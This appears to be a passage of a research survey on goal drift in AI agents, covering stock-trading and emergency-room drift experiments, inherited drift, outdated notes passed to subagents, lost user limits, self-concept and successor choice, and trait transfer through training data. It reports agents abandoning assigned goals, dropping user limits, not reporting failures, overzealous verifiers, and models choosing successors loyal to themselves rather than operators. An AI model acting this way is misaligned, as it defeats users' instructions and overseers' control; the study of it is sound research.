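- Something in the context pulled the agent off course. The same agent should then behave well when it starts fresh with the same instructions.
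- The agent believed something false. Correcting the belief should then correct the behaviour.
- The agent has a stable goal of its own. It should then pursue that goal even in a fresh context, with clear instructions and accurate information.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has drifted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general criterion for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence.

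### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, gave each agent a goal such as maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score was how far this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its original goal. For example, an agent that invested 80 per cent in those stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2.

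The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt told them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the drift, since an agent told simply to maximise profits might reasonably think its stakeholders' other wishes still counted.

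A harder version tested whether an instrumental goal would turn into a final one. The agents had to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold. The other three models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer profit phase.

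To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. The agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. The agents seem to have copied whatever their context showed them doing, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. A learned preference for profit would not explain the rise, because the random strings showed no pursuit of profit.

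### Taking over a drifting agent's work

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading task with newer models in March 2026. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Their drift score at each step was

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

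The score is 0 if all the money is in suitable stocks and 1 if it is all in unsuitable ones. When the goal was profit, all the newer models stayed at or very near 0 through 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o-mini drifted.

Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for 10 steps with the assigned goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out.

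| Situation | Newer models that consistently kept or returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| Starting fresh, under pressure | All |
| Taking over after 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after a temporary goal lasting 16 steps | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Taking over after a temporary goal lasting 32 steps | GPT-5.1 |

In the last case, most of the other models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Arike and colleagues had seen a milder form of this effect. In their version with a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own record, but sometimes did when continuing GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less when continuing Claude's.

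Pressure from the context fits these results best, since the same models kept to the same goal when they started fresh. Another test supports this: Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model pursued profit for 15 steps, and both continued to do so after the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B followed the record in both tests, having drifted towards environmental stocks when given GPT-4o-mini's record, so a preference for profit does not explain its behaviour.

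Unclear wording also contributed to drift. GPT-5-mini drifted until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. How reliably a model followed the system prompt did not predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, but was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

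The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages urged them to prioritise by medical need. Of the models that took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent drifting under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

The pressure that produced the original result in 2024 models hardly affected 2025 models. Most of the 2025 models still showed inherited drift, though GPT-5.1 avoided it. The study included no models released in 2026.

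### Outdated conclusions

A subagent can also go wrong because its creator passes on an outdated belief. Hu and Ramachandran studied this in October 2026, in *The Delegation Danger Band*, with tasks such as finding the largest category of spending. Suppose a parent agent sees $70 of groceries and $50 of dining, and notes that groceries are highest. Two more restaurant bills then bring dining to $115, and the parent notes that dining is now highest. A child agent that inherits everything sees all the bills, the correct note and the outdated one.

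The bills always contained enough information for the child to work out the answer. Hu and Ramachandran compared its accuracy in three cases: with only the bills, with the correct note added, and with the correct note plus up to 32 copies of the outdated note added. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Size of Qwen3 model, in parameters | Evidence only | With correct note | With correct note and 32 outdated copies |
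|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 4 billion | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 8 billion | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 14 billion | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with the full inheritance than with the evidence alone. For the smallest model, the outdated notes cancelled the benefit of the correct one. The larger models almost ignored the outdated notes, but only because they could compare them with the correct one. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note and left the outdated copies, accuracy fell to 0.10 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

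This failure comes from false beliefs rather than different goals. At least 94 per cent of the wrong answers given after full inheritance repeated the outdated conclusion. Replacing the outdated notes with neutral text of the same length removed the harm, so the content of the notes caused it, not their length. If the child had been optimising for something other than the right answer, there would be no reason to expect its answers to improve when a false note was removed.

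The harm also appeared when the parent agent wrote both notes itself. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was then 0.43 lower than when it saw only the evidence. Letting it reason before answering did not help in a smaller test, but putting the outdated notes first instead of last did.

The range of model sizes that are harmed varies. Among Llama models, the 1-billion and 3-billion versions were both harmed on a counting task, while the 8-billion version mostly resisted but was harmed on some addition problems. On two existing question-answering datasets, no model did significantly worse than with the evidence alone. Hu and Ramachandran tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the most capable agents. Their remedy is to pass on only the current conclusion, which raised average accuracy across the four smaller Qwen3 models from 0.74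 to 0.95.

Agents can also form false beliefs because too little information passes between them. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that could not open the World Bank's website and did not report this, so the main agent kept sending it back. In another case, a main agent rejected a subagent's correct publication date for a novel because it trusted its own memory more.

### Lost limits and narrow roles

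*MasDrift* (2026) describes tasks that pass from agent to agent with the goal intact, while the limits set by the user weaken, disappear and are finally broken. The natural explanation is poor specification, in that the last agent receives the goal without the limits, even if the user's original instructions were perfect. Researchers could test this by restating the limits to the last agent and seeing whether it then obeys them.

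An agent can also put its own role ahead of the overall task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough. The searchers revise them repeatedly, which can turn a success into a failure. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the verifier giving too much weight to its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt.

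Researchers added a supervising agent that monitors the work and can send guidance or require another attempt. In a search team with five roles, they scored from 0 to 100 how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

| Supervision at every handoff | Average score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained supervisor | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Supervisor trained on task results | 47.8 | 11.9 |

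The untrained supervisor did more harm than good, perhaps because it too kept requesting more work. Training it on final results helped, but the improvement does not show what was wrong with the team, because a supervisor's message can supply a missing fact as well as remind the agents of the goal.

A verifier might reject a good answer because it wrongly judges the answer to be false, or because its role sets too high a standard. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking it, before it decides, how likely the answer is to be right. If it gives 95 per cent and still rejects the answer, the problem is its standard, whereas a figure of 20 per cent would point to a mistaken belief. They could then tell it in its instructions how much extra work further revisions take. Only a verifier that still rejected answers it rated almost certainly right would appear to have a stable goal of its own.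 Shen and colleagues' single-agent experiments used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to do the work, so they don't show how often the strongest models behave this way.

### Choosing and shaping a successor

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, then asked them what kind of successor they would build. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was its goal, and so on. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions.

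Each model then responded to a hypothetical scenario in which it had built a more capable successor with no goals yet. The model could train the successor as a continuation of itself, put the successor under its own authority, or make the successor follow the operator, meaning whoever runs the system.

| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Under the model's authority | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
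| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Models tended to choose continuation when the successor could carry on whatever they had learned to identify with. Omohundro expected agents to preserve their goals in order to achieve them, but in these experiments a description of the self was enough to produce a similar choice.

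The questions came in short, fresh prompts, so accumulated context does not explain the differences. A lasting disposition fits better, but the models may only have been answering in character. Their answers also depended heavily on the options offered. In another scenario, with no option to follow the operator, the models without special training chose to give the successor their own preferences 98 per cent of the time. The two answers are compatible, since a successor could share a model's preferences and still follow the operator, but they show that inferring a goal from one question is risky.

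No successor existed in these experiments, so they cannot show whether a model's goals carry over to one. A better test would give a model real control over a successor's training and then put the successor in situations where the model's goal and the operator's goal require different actions.

Agents trained a model to lead them in an experiment by AI Village, a project that runs several AI agents together in public. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. They began with a small model that could do little more than send a chat message. After the organisers told them to use the most capable model available, they trained a copy of Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples of a calm, concise, consensus-building leader. The trained model directed them for 20 hours over five days, often writing in capital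 letters, while they built a working dashboard.

The agents did not seem to pass on the values their models express. When AI Village asked separate instances of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about good leadership, both argued against micromanagement, yet the GPT-5.5 agent had defined the leader as little more than a tool for handing out tasks. The agents may have thought the assignment asked only for the minimum that would count, or their long working history may have changed their choices. AI Village notes that a single run can't settle this. Repeating the task with fresh agents and comparing the trained leader with an untrained Kimi given the same 22 examples in its prompt would both help.

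*DecisionBench* (2026) found that, when choosing among existing subagents, GPT-5.5 delegated to models from its own developer 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though over only 52 delegations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 0.70 times as often as chance, and Anthropic's models showed no clear preference. GPT-5.5 might favour related models because they are related, or because it believes they are better at the work. Hiding the models' names and showing only their past results would help distinguish these explanations.

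A developer can also try to stop a model from passing on its own behaviour. Anthropic has used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train particular alignment failures out of other models. The agents may not copy behaviour from themselves or a stronger model into the model they train, and the result is scored on a fixed benchmark.

### Traits that pass through training data

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed traits over generations of models. They gave a first model a trait such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then trained the original model on the first model's output to make the next generation, and repeated the process. The traits usually faded or held steady, and with enough data one persisted for 20 generations without growing.

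In 270 runs that used free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale only 12 times. Small changes in setup could also prevent growth. Superstitious optimism grew in one chat experiment that started from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when the researchers used 26. When traits grew, the models usually became less coherent, and one ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

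With preference training, however, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Each generation started from the previous one and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this growth, which fits the argument that errors compound when each generation builds on the last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that it is still unknown how well goals survive longer series of updates.

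These traits appeared in answers to new questions, so they were more lasting than drift caused by one long record. But an optimistic tone alone doesn't show that a model has a different utility function. Researchers would also need to test whether a model gives anything up for its trait, for instance by choosing a worse investment because it seems lucky.

Traits can even pass through data that seems unrelated to them. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the best-known example. A teacher model that prefers owls writes something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, and a student model trained on that output becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

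Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. It requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Earlier work found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explanation applies to those results.

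*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of owls. Using a teacher that hates owls could distinguish the two. If the student also came to avoid owls, it would have acquired the preference, but if it only mentioned them more often, it would have acquired just the concept.
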